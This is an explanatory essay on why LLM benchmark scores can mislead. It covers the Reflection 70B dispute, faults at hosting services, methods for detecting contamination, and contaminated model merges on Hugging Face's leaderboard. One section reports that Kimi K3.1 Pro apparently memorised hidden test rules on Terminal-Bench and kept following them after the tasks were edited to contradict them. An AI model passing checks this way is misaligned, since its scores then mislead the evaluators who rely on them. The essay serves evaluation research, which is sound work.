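On 5 September 2024 Matt Shumer, who ran the small company OthersideAI, released Reflection 70B and called it the world's top open-source model. It was a fine-tuned version of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, trained to look for and correct mistakes in its own answers. Shumer said it beat OpenAI's GPT-4o on several benchmarks and could compete with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to The Decoder's *World's "best open-source model" falls short of promised performance* (2024).

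Outsiders could not repeat the scores. Artificial Analysis described its tests in a statement that Enigrand reposted in *Third party evaluation on this so-called "LLM"*. The released weights performed worse than the Llama model they came from. Shumer blamed a faulty upload and gave some testers access to a private service. The model on that service did much better, though still not as well as announced, and Artificial Analysis could not verify which model it was testing. Weights uploaded later also did significantly worse than the private service.

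Some users accused Shumer of fraud. Others noticed answers that suggested the private service was passing requests to Claude. On 10 September Shumer apologised for getting ahead of himself. VentureBeat's *Reflection 70B model maker breaks silence amid fraud accusations* (2024) reports that Sahil Chaudhary, whose company Glaive had supplied the training data, admitted that the scores he had given Shumer "haven't been reproducible so far". Shumer had invested in Glaive and did not mention the investment at the launch.

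Chaudhary published the weights, training data and evaluation code about a month after the launch, along with new scores. VentureBeat's *Reflection 70B saga continues as training data provider releases post-mortem report* (2024) gives both sets:

| Benchmark | Announced (%) | Chaudhary's rerun (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 89.9 | 90.9 |
| GPQA (science) | 55.3 | 55.6 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 91.0 | 89.0 |
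| MATH (competition problems) | 79.7 | 70.8 |
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 99.2 | 95.2 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 90.1 | 87.6 |

He attributed the inflated mathematics scores to a bug in how the evaluation code handled replies from an outside service. He could reproduce some of the answers that mentioned Claude but denied that the service had ever used Claude. Shumer conceded that the model had not achieved the reported benchmark scores.

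A bug explains the nine points on MATH, but not why the released weights did worse than plain Llama in independent tests. Files published in October also cannot prove what was running on a private server in September. Whether or not anyone intended to deceive, the announcement failed the most basic test, because people who downloaded the model could not reproduce the announced results.

Before the launch, Shumer's team checked its training data for overlap with the benchmarks, but that check could not have revealed a bug in the scoring code. It makes sense to repeat a score before looking for contamination, because the second run may not produce a high score that needs explaining.

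### When the host is at fault

Most testers rent access to large open models from hosting companies. Hosts set up the software themselves and may compress (quantize) the weights to save memory. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* identifies faults at these services as the biggest source of evaluation errors, especially for newer models. These faults usually make an open model look worse than it is.

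Hosts of the same open model vary a good deal. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) studied open models on 29 services in late 2025 and found differences in speed, error reporting and the amount of text each service accepted. It did not compare the quality of the answers. *DiFR* (2025) came closer to this by sending the same 2,000 prompts to five hosts of Llama 3.1 8B and measuring how far their outputs departed from those of a reference copy. Some hosts matched it closely and others did not. A departure may come from heavy quantization or from a harmless difference in how the host formats the prompt.

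Moonshot ran into this problem with Kimi K2 Thinking, when users reported benchmark scores that looked wrong. Many of them had used the wrong sampling settings, as Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* explains. These settings control how much chance enters into the choice of each token. Moonshot fixed them on its own service, but still found widespread differences between its service and other hosts. With Kimi K2.6 it released the Kimi Vendor Verifier, a set of six checks that a host or customer can use to look for particular faults:

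1. A preliminary check confirms that the service enforces the right settings. The host must pass it before going on.
2. OCRBench, a five-minute test of reading text in images, shows whether image input works at all.
3. MMMU Pro, a set of questions about varied images, shows whether the host prepares them correctly.
4. AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, requires long answers. These expose quantization damage and memory faults that short answers hide.
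5. A tool test shows whether the model calls tools in the same situations as on Moonshot's service, and in the correct format.
6. SWE-Bench tests a whole programming job. Moonshot has not released this part.

The full set took about 15 hours on two servers with eight AI chips each. Moonshot publishes its own results along with the settings. On AIME, for example, its model averaged 98.4% over 32 runs with a budget of 98,304 tokens.

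The verifier measures whether a host matches Moonshot, so it cannot show that Moonshot's launch scores were right. Moonshot also competes with these hosts for customers and gains if they look unreliable. But anyone can run the published checks, and testing the model on a host that passes them is fairer.

CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro by running the weights on rented chips, with the settings DeepSeek recommends, instead of using an outside host. It first reproduced DeepSeek's own score on GPQA Diamond. When V4 Pro then did worse on CAISI's tests than on DeepSeek's, a badly installed model was an unlikely explanation. But GPQA consists of single questions and does not involve tools, so a fault in tool calls could ruin a long programming task without affecting the GPQA score. Reproducing one of the developer's agent scores as well would check for such a fault.

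### The order of checks

The search for faults should begin with those that are easiest to find. Reading 20 or so of the model's outputs takes little time and will reveal several of them. AISBench's *Reproducing Dataset Evaluation Results from Large Language Model (LLM) Papers (Technical Reports)* adds that the output limit, the prompt and the method of extracting answers must all match the developer's. If the developer has not published these details, a failed rerun is weaker evidence against the score, but the score also deserves less trust. If the details match, the checks below find no faults, and the difference between the rerun and the announced score is still too large to be due to chance, the announced score should not count as evidence of parity.

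| Check | Symptom of a fault |
|---|---|
| 1. Are these the released weights? | The developer's private service beats the download, or the version tested was never released, as with Meta's Llama 4 on Arena |
| 2. Is the token budget large enough? | Empty answers, or answers that stop in mid-sentence |
| 3. Does the harness read answers correctly? | Outputs contain the right answer but score zero |
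| 4. Does a well-known model get its usual score? | The well-known model is also several points off |
| 5. Do the prompt, examples and number of attempts match? | The gap shrinks when the tester copies the developer's method |
| 6. Do the effort and sampling settings match? | Answers are much shorter or more erratic than the developer's samples |
| 7. Is the host serving the model properly? | Scores differ between hosts, tool calls are malformed, or only long answers go wrong |
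| 8. Do the scaffold and test computer match? | Question-and-answer scores agree but agent scores do not, or the logs show crashes |
| 9. Does the order of the options matter? | The model picks one letter far too often, and its score changes after a shuffle |
| 10. Does the result hold on a second run? | The score moves by as much as the gap in dispute |

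## Checking whether the model has seen the test

Even a score that anyone can reproduce may be misleading, because the test questions may have been in the model's training data. This contamination can happen by accident, since developers train on far more text than they can read. Judging a claim of parity requires knowing how much contamination raised each model's score.

### How test questions get into training data

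Most benchmarks are public. According to *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026), copies of new ones soon spread to code repositories, forums and other datasets. Developers who gather training text from the web pick up these copies, often with the answers next to the questions.

Copies with different wording are harder to notice. MATH, a set of competition problems, has a training set that developers are free to use and a separate test set. One test question is "How many three-digit positive integers are multiples of 11?", and the training set contains "How many positive 3-digit numbers are divisible by 11?" *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (Yang, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) reports 79 such near-copies. A translation of a test question can leak it in the same way.

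Developers also train models on text that other models wrote. CodeAlpaca, a set of 20,000 programming exercises written by an OpenAI model, includes rephrased versions of 21 of HumanEval's 164 problems. Some matches may be coincidental, since one is the obvious exercise of adding the numbers from 1 to *n*.

A contaminated dataset can affect every model whose developers use it, and a merged model can inherit the problem from any of the models it combines. MathInstruct, a collection for fine-tuning models on mathematics, contained rephrased versions of 769 of the 5,000 test questions in the MATH benchmark. Even developers who filter their data make mistakes. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) found exact copies of at least 49.5% of the logic benchmark ZebraLogic in the published reinforcement learning data for the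 Allen Institute for AI's Olmo 3 models. The institute had reported results on that benchmark and has since corrected the error.

### How much contamination can raise a score

In an extreme test, Yang and colleagues had a language model reword the questions of three benchmarks, then fine-tuned small Llama models on the reworded versions, with 16 passes through the MMLU set. Llama 2 13B rose from 54.8% to 85.9% on the original MMLU, about level with GPT-4, and from 28.7% to 95.3% on GSM8K, a test of school arithmetic. The programming model CodeLlama 13B rose from 36.0% to 81.1% on HumanEval, where GPT-4 scored 67.0%. Models with 13 billion parameters could therefore match the frontier scores of 2023 on three well-known benchmarks without being fine-tuned on the exact text of any test question.

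Test questions make up a much smaller share of real training data. Spiesberger and colleagues estimated that about 4 training items in 10,000 duplicate the content of a benchmark question. They fine-tuned three models on data in which the same share of items duplicated questions from MuSR, a test of reasoning about short narratives. Accuracy rose by 10 to 11 points on MuSR questions that had no duplicates in the training data. The models had learned how to do that particular test, and in related experiments the gains mostly did not carry over to similar benchmarks.

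Deleting the leaked questions may not fix a score, because the leak may have raised the score on the remaining questions too. However, this result comes from an experiment with duplicates that the researchers made. They found no copies of MuSR in the parts of Olmo 3's data that they searched.

### Searching the training data

The simplest check looks for sequences of words that occur in both the training data and the test. OpenAI looked for matches of 13 consecutive words for GPT-3 and 50 consecutive characters for GPT-4. The search is fast, but it requires the training data, which few developers publish. It can also flag different questions that merely share text, such as the answer options "True, True" and "False, False".

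The main weakness of searching for matching text is that it misses reworded questions. In a trial on three MMLU subjects, a search for ten-word matches found none of the questions that Yang and colleagues had rephrased or translated. Their own method, which worked much better, converts each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, finds the training items closest to each test question, and asks a strong language model whether any of them is the same question.

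Spiesberger and colleagues used a similar method on all of Olmo 3's fine-tuning data and 1% of the text from its earlier training. They found at least one item with the same content for every problem in MBPP, a test of short Python programs, and for 76% of a set of problems from the programming contest site CodeForces. No single published filter, including those of OpenAI and Anthropic, removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates.

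The MBPP figure is less serious than it sounds because MBPP includes tasks such as flattening a nested list, which any large collection of code will contain, and a model that learns them has learned some programming. The CodeForces figure is more troubling because those problems are supposed to require original thought.

### Looking for traces in the model

Without the training data, a tester has to look for signs of the test in the model itself. One method, Min-K%, uses the probabilities that a model gives to each token of a test question. Unseen text usually contains a few tokens that surprise the model. If the model has seen the text before, even those tokens should be fairly probable. The method takes the K% of tokens with the lowest probabilities and averages their logarithms:

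Min-K% score = (1/*n*) Σ log *p*(token | the text before it)

where the sum runs over those *n* least likely tokens. For a question of 50 tokens and K = 20, it uses the ten least likely. A high score suggests that the model has seen the question. But a question may also score high because its wording is predictable, so the tester needs similar questions that the model has certainly not seen for comparison. The method also requires access to the probabilities, which many closed services do not provide.

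Oren and colleagues proposed a test in 2023 that uses the order of the questions. A benchmark is usually a file with its questions in a fixed, arbitrary order. A model that has never seen the file has no reason to find that order more probable than any other. The tester proceeds as follows:

1. Compute the probability that the model gives to the whole list of questions in the published order.
2. Shuffle the list *m* times and compute the probability of each shuffled version.
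3. Count the shuffled versions that are at least as probable as the published one, and call this number *b*.
4. Calculate *p* = (1 + *b*)/(1 + *m*).

If the model gives the published order a higher probability than all 99 shuffles, *p* is 0.01, meaning an uncontaminated model would have a 1% chance of producing this result. Few other methods have so clear a limit on false alarms. But the test misses paraphrases, scattered single questions and copies in a different order, and it requires access to the model's probabilities.

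Some models simply write the test out. Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, gave four Chinese base models a few solved examples and one test question, and let them continue after answering. Baidu's ERNIE 5.5 Flash went on to produce the next questions from the test file, in order and with the correct answers. In one case it even reproduced the misspelling "examble" from the original. The researchers counted a question as leaked only if the model reproduced all of it, including the options and the reference answer. They then recalculated each model's average over 20 benchmarks with every leaked question marked wrong:

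| Base model | HumanEval leaked | GSM8K leaked | Average score | Average with leaked questions marked wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE 5.5 Flash (Baidu) | 96.3% | 80.1% | 85.2 | 68.6 |
| MiMo V2.5 (Xiaomi) | 73.8% | 4.4% | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| Hy3 preview (Tencent) | 6.7% | 5.1% | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 9.1% | 0.8% | 78.0 | 76.5 |

ERNIE fell from first place to last, which is about as close to proof of contamination as an outsider can get. But the last column does not measure ability, because ERNIE's HumanEval score dropped from 100% to 3.7%, and it could surely have solved many of those problems without having seen them. The correction can also be too small. HumanEval+ is a stricter version of HumanEval with the same problems, yet only 6.1% of it counted as leaked for ERNIE, probably because the two versions have different reference solutions. A model that recites nothing may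 still have trained on the test.

A related method gives the model the beginning of a question and checks whether it can complete the rest. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave models the first 60% of each question in MATH-500, a subset of MATH. Alibaba's open model Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6% of the questions word for word, and Llama 3.1 8B completed 3.8%. Neither model completed any questions from a benchmark that came out after both models.

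The result depends on how much of the question the model gets. The 2025 AIME took place after both models were released. Given the first 80% of each of its 30 problems, Qwen completed five exactly and Llama three. Given the first 60%, neither completed any. The last few words of a problem are often easy to guess, so a short remainder produces false alarms. *How Much Is Left Matters* (2026) is about this weakness.

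### Writing a parallel test

A more direct way to measure inflation is to write a new test that closely resembles the old one and compare the scores. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) did this for GSM8K in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. Annotators for the company Scale AI wrote new arithmetic problems without help from language models. The researchers matched these to GSM8K by the number of solution steps and the size of the answer, which left 1,205 problems. They called the test GSM1k and kept it private.

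Every model would have done worse on the new problems if they had been harder, so the researchers compared GSM1k, the new set, with GSM8k, the old one. They asked people to pick out the one GSM1k problem in a group of five, and people succeeded 21.8% of the time, when guessing would give 20%. In 15 minutes, other people solved an average of 4.4 GSM1k problems and 4.1 GSM8k problems, so GSM1k was probably no harder and perhaps slightly easier.

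The worst-affected models scored about eight points lower on GSM1k. Scores dropped for nearly all versions of Microsoft's Phi and Mistral's models, and dropped less for Yi, Xwin, Gemma and CodeLlama. The GPT, Claude and Gemini models showed little or no drop, as did Mistral Large, Mistral's strongest model. Several lesser-known models near the top of the Open LLM Leaderboard did much worse on the new test.

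With about 1,200 problems in each test, the margin of error for a model near 75% is about 3.5 points. A drop of two or three points in one model could therefore be chance, but a drop of eight points could not. A smaller drop that recurs across a whole family of models is also hard to explain by chance.

Leaked questions probably caused only part of the drop in scores. Scores tended to drop more for models that gave a higher probability to the text of GSM8K, but the rank correlation was only 0.36. The Llemma models had a few GSM8K questions in their published training data, yet their scores barely dropped. One of the models with the largest drops gave the text a fairly low probability. Developers can also inflate a score by training on similar problems or by choosing the version of a model that does best on the benchmark.

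A model whose score dropped may still be able to reason. Phi-2 lost six points but solved more than half of the new problems. It is also possible for a model to have seen the old test and show no drop. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the strongest models had learned arithmetic well enough for the leak to make no difference, because it seems unlikely that Mistral kept the test out of only its largest model's training data. That kind of contamination is harmless to a claim of parity. A parallel test measures how much a score is inflated, which is more useful to know than whether the model has seen the questions, but writing one and matching its difficulty to the original takes work.

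### Reasoning models and reinforcement learning

Current models get much of their ability from reinforcement learning, which makes contamination harder to detect. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) deliberately contaminated a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model by fine-tuning it on clean data plus worked answers to half the questions in six benchmarks. It averaged 47.2%, compared with 38.4% for the same model fine-tuned on clean data alone.

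At this stage, Min-K% and similar methods could still partly detect the contamination. Given one question the model had trained on and one it had not, they ranked the two correctly about 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A short round of reinforcement learning on clean questions then made every detection method tested less accurate, but the contaminated model still scored about five points higher than a clean model that had gone through the same steps.

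Wang and colleagues also took models that were already good at reasoning and, as the last step of training, fine-tuned them on test questions with worked solutions. Most detection methods then did little better than guessing, because the models had also become more confident on the unseen half of each test, leaving almost no difference between the halves to detect. A clean result from Min-K% is therefore very weak evidence that a reasoning model has not seen the test.

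Researchers have since developed ways to detect contamination from reinforcement learning. *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models* (2025) proposes checking whether a model's reasoning on a question has narrowed to one fixed path. This improved average detection scores by up to 30% over older methods. *LaRA* (Gwak, Kwak and colleagues, 2026) examines how the model represents a question internally, layer by layer. This method also beat those that use only the model's output, but it requires the model's weights, so it works only on open models.

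Contamination can also mislead researchers about which training methods work. Several teams had reported that Qwen2.5 models got better at mathematics through reinforcement learning even when the rewards were random. Wu and colleagues saw the same effect on MATH-500, but on newly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards produced steady improvement. The random rewards had apparently helped the model retrieve answers it had already memorized.

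The most important recent case is Kimi K3.1 Pro's score of 67% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, up from K3's 13%. Each task in the benchmark comes with hidden tests that check the model's work. In November 2026, Schaeffer and Räuker of R40 Research reported that K3.1 Pro stated rules from these tests in 23% of its attempts, although the instructions did not contain them, while K3 never did. When Schaeffer and Räuker edited a task to contradict such a rule, K3.1 Pro still followed the old rule.

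Qin and colleagues repeated part of this work. When the models solved tasks normally, K3.1 Pro's output included a possible hidden rule on nine of 63 tasks, and K3's did on one. When the researchers prompted the models to list their instructions, K3.1 Pro did so on 34 of 66 tasks and K3 on six. On a task to harmonise a melody in the style of Bach, K3.1 Pro's output included all four vocal ranges that the hidden test checks. This example is not conclusive, because music textbooks give similar ranges. The counts are not conclusive either, because an automatic judge made them. The edited tasks are better evidence, because a model that was only guessing sensible rules should have followed the new instructions.

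It is unclear how much this raised K3.1 Pro's score. If it solved the nine tasks only because it remembered the rules, that would account for about 14 points of the 54-point rise. If the same were true of the 34 tasks, they would account for nearly all of the rise, but a model that can recall a rule may not have needed that rule to solve the task. Qin and colleagues tested only the two Kimi models this way, so their results do not show whether closed models would do better.

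### Closed models and SWE-bench Verified

Closed developers also train on text from the web and have reported having the same problem. OpenAI found 25% of HumanEval in GPT-4's training data. *Data Contamination Report from the 2024 CONDA Shared Task* (Sainz, García-Ferrero and colleagues, 2024) collected 566 reports from researchers, and most of the reports about models concerned closed models. GPT-3 had 24 reports of contaminated tests and GPT-4 had 16, compared with five for Mistral and three for Llama 2. These numbers partly reflect who checked for contamination, since some closed developers searched their own data and published the results.

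Outsiders can test a closed model by hiding one wrong option in a multiple-choice question and asking the model to supply the missing text word for word. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 supplied the exact text more often for existing benchmarks than for newly generated questions.

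The best-documented case is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks that developers widely used to compare their models. In each task, the model must fix a real fault in one of 12 public Python projects, and the original fixes are also public. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) explains why the company stopped reporting scores on it.

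One reason was faulty tests. OpenAI had engineers examine 138 tasks that its model o3 did not solve reliably, and 59.4% of them had serious flaws. Those roughly 82 tasks make up about 16% of the benchmark. Some tests, for example, required a function name that the instructions never mentioned, so they rejected correct solutions.

The other reason was contamination. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the hidden test required a parameter called `edit_only`, and the model's reasoning included the parameter and roughly which version of the software had introduced it. When a benchmark's tests are flawed, a model that has memorized the original fix can pass a task it would otherwise fail.

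OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models about each task for up to 15 turns to try to get them to reveal what they remembered. GPT-5.2 produced the exact fix for one task from a short hint. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the original code. Gemini 3 Flash gave word-for-word details of a task and its fix from only the task's ID. GPT-5 had the solutions and could have leaked them in its questions, so OpenAI had another model check for leaks. OpenAI competes with the developers of the other two models, but it found the problem in its own model first. It published examples but no rate for each model, so its post doesn't show which developer gained most.

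Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed". OpenAI's probes had found fewer and milder cases of contamination in SWE-Bench Pro, so OpenAI recommended it as a replacement. OpenAI later audited SWE-Bench Pro and estimated that about 30% of its tasks are broken.

### When both models have seen the test

It is tempting to think that contamination cancels out if both models have it. Usually it does not. Suppose a model remembers the answers to a share *m* of the questions, chosen at random, and solves a share *p* of the others. Its score is then

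score = *m* + (1 − *m*)*p*

If two models remember the same share, the gap between their scores shrinks by the factor (1 − *m*). Take a closed model that can really solve 80% of the questions and an open model that can solve 60%:

| Who remembers half of the answers | Closed model's score | Open model's score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 80% | 60% | 20 points |
| Both | 90% | 80% | 10 points |
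| Only the open model | 80% | 80% | None |
| Only the closed model | 90% | 60% | 30 points |

If both models have seen the test to the same extent, the weaker model looks closer to the stronger one than it is. If only the closed model has seen it, an open model that has caught up can appear far behind. Leaked questions are not a random sample of the test, so these patterns are only a guide to the direction of the error.

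Testers are more likely to find contamination in open models because those models are easier to examine. Correcting only the open model's score therefore puts it at an unfair disadvantage, since a lack of evidence of contamination in a closed model may only mean that nobody could check. A fairer method is to compare both models on a parallel test, or on one that neither developer could have seen. If the gap between them stays the same, contamination of the old test had little effect on the comparison.

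No one has yet done this for Terminal-Bench 4.0, and K3.1 Pro seems to have memorized some of that benchmark's hidden rules. Until someone does, K3.1 Pro's narrow lead over Claude Opus 5.5 there is poor evidence that it is the better model.

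## Merged models and the Open LLM Leaderboard

Between 2023 and 2025, hobbyists often backed claims about their models by citing their rank on Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard. Anyone could enter a model, and Hugging Face ran the same tests on every entry, but the test questions were public. In the winter of 2023–24, models whose training data probably included some of those questions came to dominate the ranking of small models, largely because people kept merging them with each other.

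### Version 1

The leaderboard began as an internal tool. A Hugging Face team found it nearly impossible to compare published models, because developers gave scores without the code used to produce them and often chose the prompts that suited their own model best. According to Hugging Face's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again*, the team decided to ask every model the same questions in the same order. The team ran the EleutherAI harness on spare capacity in the company's computing cluster.

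The leaderboard's first version had four multiple-choice benchmarks: MMLU, the ARC science questions, HellaSwag (what happens next in a short scene) and TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions). In autumn 2023, lead maintainer Clémentine Fourrier announced three more in *NEW! OpenLLMLeaderboard 2023 fall update* (clefourrier, 2023). GSM8K tests school arithmetic, WinoGrande asks which of two words fits a gap in a sentence, and DROP asks for facts and simple calculations from a paragraph of Wikipedia. Hugging Face reran more than 2,000 models on the new tests, which took the equivalent of one AI chip running for a year.

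Hugging Face removed DROP from the leaderboard after a scoring fault. The harness let each model write until its first full stop and scored everything it wrote. Mistral 7B correctly answered "10" to one question, but then began a new passage about a basketball team, which lowered its score. Hugging Face's *Open LLM Leaderboard* reports that most models scored below 10 out of 100. The fault was the second that year, after one that had lowered LLaMA's MMLU score by 15 points. The six remaining benchmarks counted equally toward a model's average, so a gain of 12 points on one raised the average by two.

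Hugging Face left closed models off the leaderboard because, according to its *FAQ*, a company can change a closed model at any time and Hugging Face could not run such a model on its own machines. First place therefore meant first among the open models that people had entered. Anyone claiming that a model matched GPT-4 had to take GPT-4's scores from elsewhere, usually from tests with different settings.

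The leaderboard had more than two million visitors in the ten months before June 2024. By then, Hugging Face had tested about 7,400 models. Some users submitted many variants at once.

### How merging works

Merging combines the weights of existing models. The models need the same structure so that every weight in one has a counterpart in the others. In late 2023, hobbyists mostly merged fine-tuned versions of Mistral 7B, a small open model. They used ready-made software, and merging took far less computing power than training.

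The simplest merge is a weighted average. If *w*_A and *w*_B are the weights of the two parents, the weights of the merged model are

*w* = *αw*_A + (1 − *α*)*w*_B

where *α* is the share of the first parent. With *α* = 0.5, a weight of 0.2 in one parent and 0.6 in the other becomes 0.4.

Many of the leaderboard's merges used spherical interpolation, or SLERP, instead. This method treats each parent's weights as an arrow in a space with a great many dimensions. The average of two arrows of equal length is shorter than either of them, because it cuts across the angle between them. SLERP swings from one arrow to the other and keeps the length:

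*w* = [sin((1 − *t*)Ω) / sin Ω] *w*_A + [sin(*t*Ω) / sin Ω] *w*_B

Here Ω is the angle between the arrows, and *t* runs from 0 (all A) to 1 (all B). If two arrows of length 1 are at a right angle, their plain average has length 0.71, while the SLERP midpoint has length 1. At 10 degrees, the plain average has length 0.996. Fine-tuning usually changes a model's weights only slightly, so the arrows for two versions of Mistral 7B point in almost the same direction, and the two formulas give nearly the same model.

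A merge can really be better than both its parents. Suppose two developers fine-tune the same base model, with weights *w*₀. Each one's training changes the weights by a part *s* that both have in common and a part *e* of its own:

*w*_A = *w*₀ + *s* + *e*_A and *w*_B = *w*₀ + *s* + *e*_B

average = *w*₀ + *s* + (*e*_A + *e*_B)/2

Averaging two models' weights fully preserves the part they have in common. If the remaining parts are unrelated and equally large, their average is only about 71% as large as either one. This shrinks errors that each model picked up from the quirks of its own training data, so the merge makes fewer mistakes, but it also shrinks skills that only one parent had. The argument is approximate, because a model's answers do not change in proportion to its weights, but it fits what users reported. One tester found that merges such as go-bruins had no glaring weak spots,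 but that their parents were better at logic and programming.

The same formula explains why a merged model keeps memorized answers to leaked test questions. If both parents trained on the questions, the answers belong to the common part, which averaging does not dilute.

### How leaked questions spread

In December 2023, users reported that two popular datasets, UltraFeedback and Nectar, contained questions from TruthfulQA. Both datasets consist of requests with several answers of differing quality. Hobbyists used them for direct preference optimisation (DPO), a type of fine-tuning that makes a model more likely to give the better of two answers. Hugging Face itself had published the affected version of UltraFeedback.

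In the thread *Potential data contamination with regards to ultrafeedback-binarized and Nectar datasets*, one user listed ten of the top 20 models as having apparent links to the two datasets. LeoScorpius was trained on Nectar. Trinity was a merge that included LeoScorpius, go-bruins-v2.1.1 came from Trinity, and GreenNodeLM-v3olet contained go-bruins. A Hugging Face employee ran an unfinished detection tool on the models and reported that they were contaminated with at least TruthfulQA. The later developers could have built on the earlier models without knowing that TruthfulQA was in the data.

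Two of the ten models came off the list. Upstage, a Korean company, had trained its SOLAR model on a version of UltraFeedback from which the Allen Institute for AI had removed the TruthfulQA questions. Another model on the list was a fine-tuned version of SOLAR.

In the second case, the developer udkai released two models, Garrulus and Turdus, and disclosed that they had been trained on WinoGrande questions, describing Turdus as "a less contaminated version". The developer reported that Turdus also scored 0.2% higher than its parent on the other five benchmarks, a gain small enough to be chance. Other people used both models in merges anyway. In early 2024 MichaelKarpe, in *[FLAG] Garrulus and Turdus based models*, listed some of these merges, including NexoNimbus-7B, which contained Garrulus, and another model that contained NexoNimbus. By this count, every 7-billion-parameter model that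 ranked above NeuralBeagle14-7B appeared to be contaminated.

NeuralBeagle14-7B itself had a doubtful ancestor, Marcoroni-7B-v3, though the case against Marcoroni is weaker than the other two. In *The Unintended Consequences of Model Merging in the AI Landscape*, rishiraj argued that the clean-up had missed Marcoroni and that users suspected it had been trained on GSM8K. Hugging Face never officially flagged the model, which its developer removed from the site. Another user pointed out that Marcoroni scored five points higher on TruthfulQA than the model it came from and called this impossible without a leak. That claim is too strong, because preference training can raise a TruthfulQA score even when the training data contains no test questions, for example by making a model more stubborn.

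People made the inflation worse by choosing the highest-scoring models to merge. The top scorer among 1,000 equally good entries will score about 3.2 standard errors above its true level, or somewhat less if the entries resemble each other. Because the leaderboard's questions stayed the same, a merge of two models that had scored high by chance kept much of that advantage.

It is hard to say how far this raised the scores overall. The tester Phil337 compared Mistral models on private questions and found that one with a leaderboard average of 66.7 performed about as well as merges that scored around 76. Larger models, such as Mistral's own Mixtral, scored below 76 but were clearly better. This is one person's judgement, and an average ten points too high would mean 60 extra points across the six benchmarks, which is a lot to attribute to leaks on two or three of them. fblgit, who had a stake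 because he developed one of Marcoroni's ancestors, objected that a few leaked arithmetic problems could not add two points on ARC.

Some users liked the contaminated models. One found go-bruins the best model for fantasy games, ahead of models with 20 billion parameters, and another praised its sense of humour. Its TruthfulQA score is still unreliable, but that doesn't mean the model was bad.

### Tracing a model's ancestry

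Anyone can do this kind of detective work on an open model, provided that its developers left enough information:

1. Find the parents. The model's page may name a base model, and many merges come with the settings file that lists their parents.
2. Do the same for each parent until the trail reaches an original base model or a model that someone has deleted.
3. For every fine-tuned ancestor, note which datasets its developer used, and in which version. SOLAR shows why the version matters.
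4. Search for the names of the ancestors and datasets in the leaderboard's discussions and its list of flagged models.
5. Compare each model's scores with its parents' scores, one benchmark at a time. A large jump on a single benchmark suggests where test questions may have entered.

For NeuralBeagle14-7B, the trail looks like this:

| Model | Method | Parents |
|---|---|---|
| NeuralBeagle14-7B | Fine-tuning | Beagle14-7B |
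| Beagle14-7B | Merge | UNA-TheBeagle-7b-v1, distilabeled-Marcoro14-7B-slerp |
| distilabeled-Marcoro14-7B-slerp | Fine-tuning | Marcoro14-7B-slerp |
| Marcoro14-7B-slerp | Merge | Mistral-7B-Merge-14-v0.1, Marcoroni-7B-v3 |
| Marcoroni-7B-v3 | Fine-tuning (DPO) | MetaMath-Cybertron-Starling |
| MetaMath-Cybertron-Starling | Merge | A version of una-cybertron-7b-v2, and others |

Hugging Face had flagged version 3 of una-cybertron for contamination but not version 2. According to rishiraj, the two versions shared a dataset. If each merge had two equal parents, una-cybertron would have contributed only an eighth of NeuralBeagle14. In practice, however, a maintainer often saw merges of several models fine-tuned on almost the same data, and merging such models barely dilutes a leak.

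Maxime Labonne, who had made both Beagle14 models and written popular guides to merging, agreed that all of these models should be flagged, including Labonne's own. Labonne was already trying to rebuild "this merge pyramid with healthier foundations".

Testing a suspected common ancestor takes much less work than testing all its descendants, as one user pointed out. It also makes the detection tool more useful, because the tool compares a model with an earlier version that should be clean. If some ancestors cannot be traced, for example because a model was deleted, an evaluator should not assume that the missing ones were clean.

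### Flagging and hiding

Hugging Face's first remedy was to flag suspicious models. A user opened a discussion with the model's name and the reason for suspicion, and a maintainer looked into it. Developers could defend themselves in the same discussion. Habib, one of the maintainers, added flagged models to a list in the leaderboard's public code, with a link to the discussion behind each flag. The site then hid these models unless a visitor chose to see them.

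Flagging dealt with the known cases, but merges appeared faster than the maintainers could check them. Testing every model would have required token probabilities that Hugging Face had not saved. One user wanted to report several models but could post only once a day because the account was new. The maintainers usually did not flag models that their developers had deleted, because these no longer appeared on the leaderboard, but models derived from them still did.

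A case could remain unresolved even when the developer cooperated. In *Temporary removal of models for investigation*, yam-peleg asked Hugging Face to take down a series of the developer's own top-scoring models while checking them for contamination. The maintainers agreed and asked for links to the relevant files, but closed the request after receiving none. A user later asked whether the models were safe to merge, because other people had already built higher-ranking models on top of them.

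As its next remedy, the leaderboard hid all merges by default, whether or not anyone suspected them. gate369 complained in *Disconcerting Perception Surrounding Invisible "Merge" Due to Open LLM Leaderboard Defaults* that this put honest merges in the same category as flagged and deleted models. The developer had reached first place several times, but most visitors never saw it. A maintainer replied that it was almost impossible to tell what merges contained, because many were by then "merges of merges of merges of deleted models". After a few rounds of merging and fine-tuning, their good scores often did not carry over to real use.

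This measure was blunt, but it worked as long as developers labelled their merges. Hugging Face began to require a description and a licence for each model, but it found no good way to make developers declare their models' parents or training data.

### Version 2

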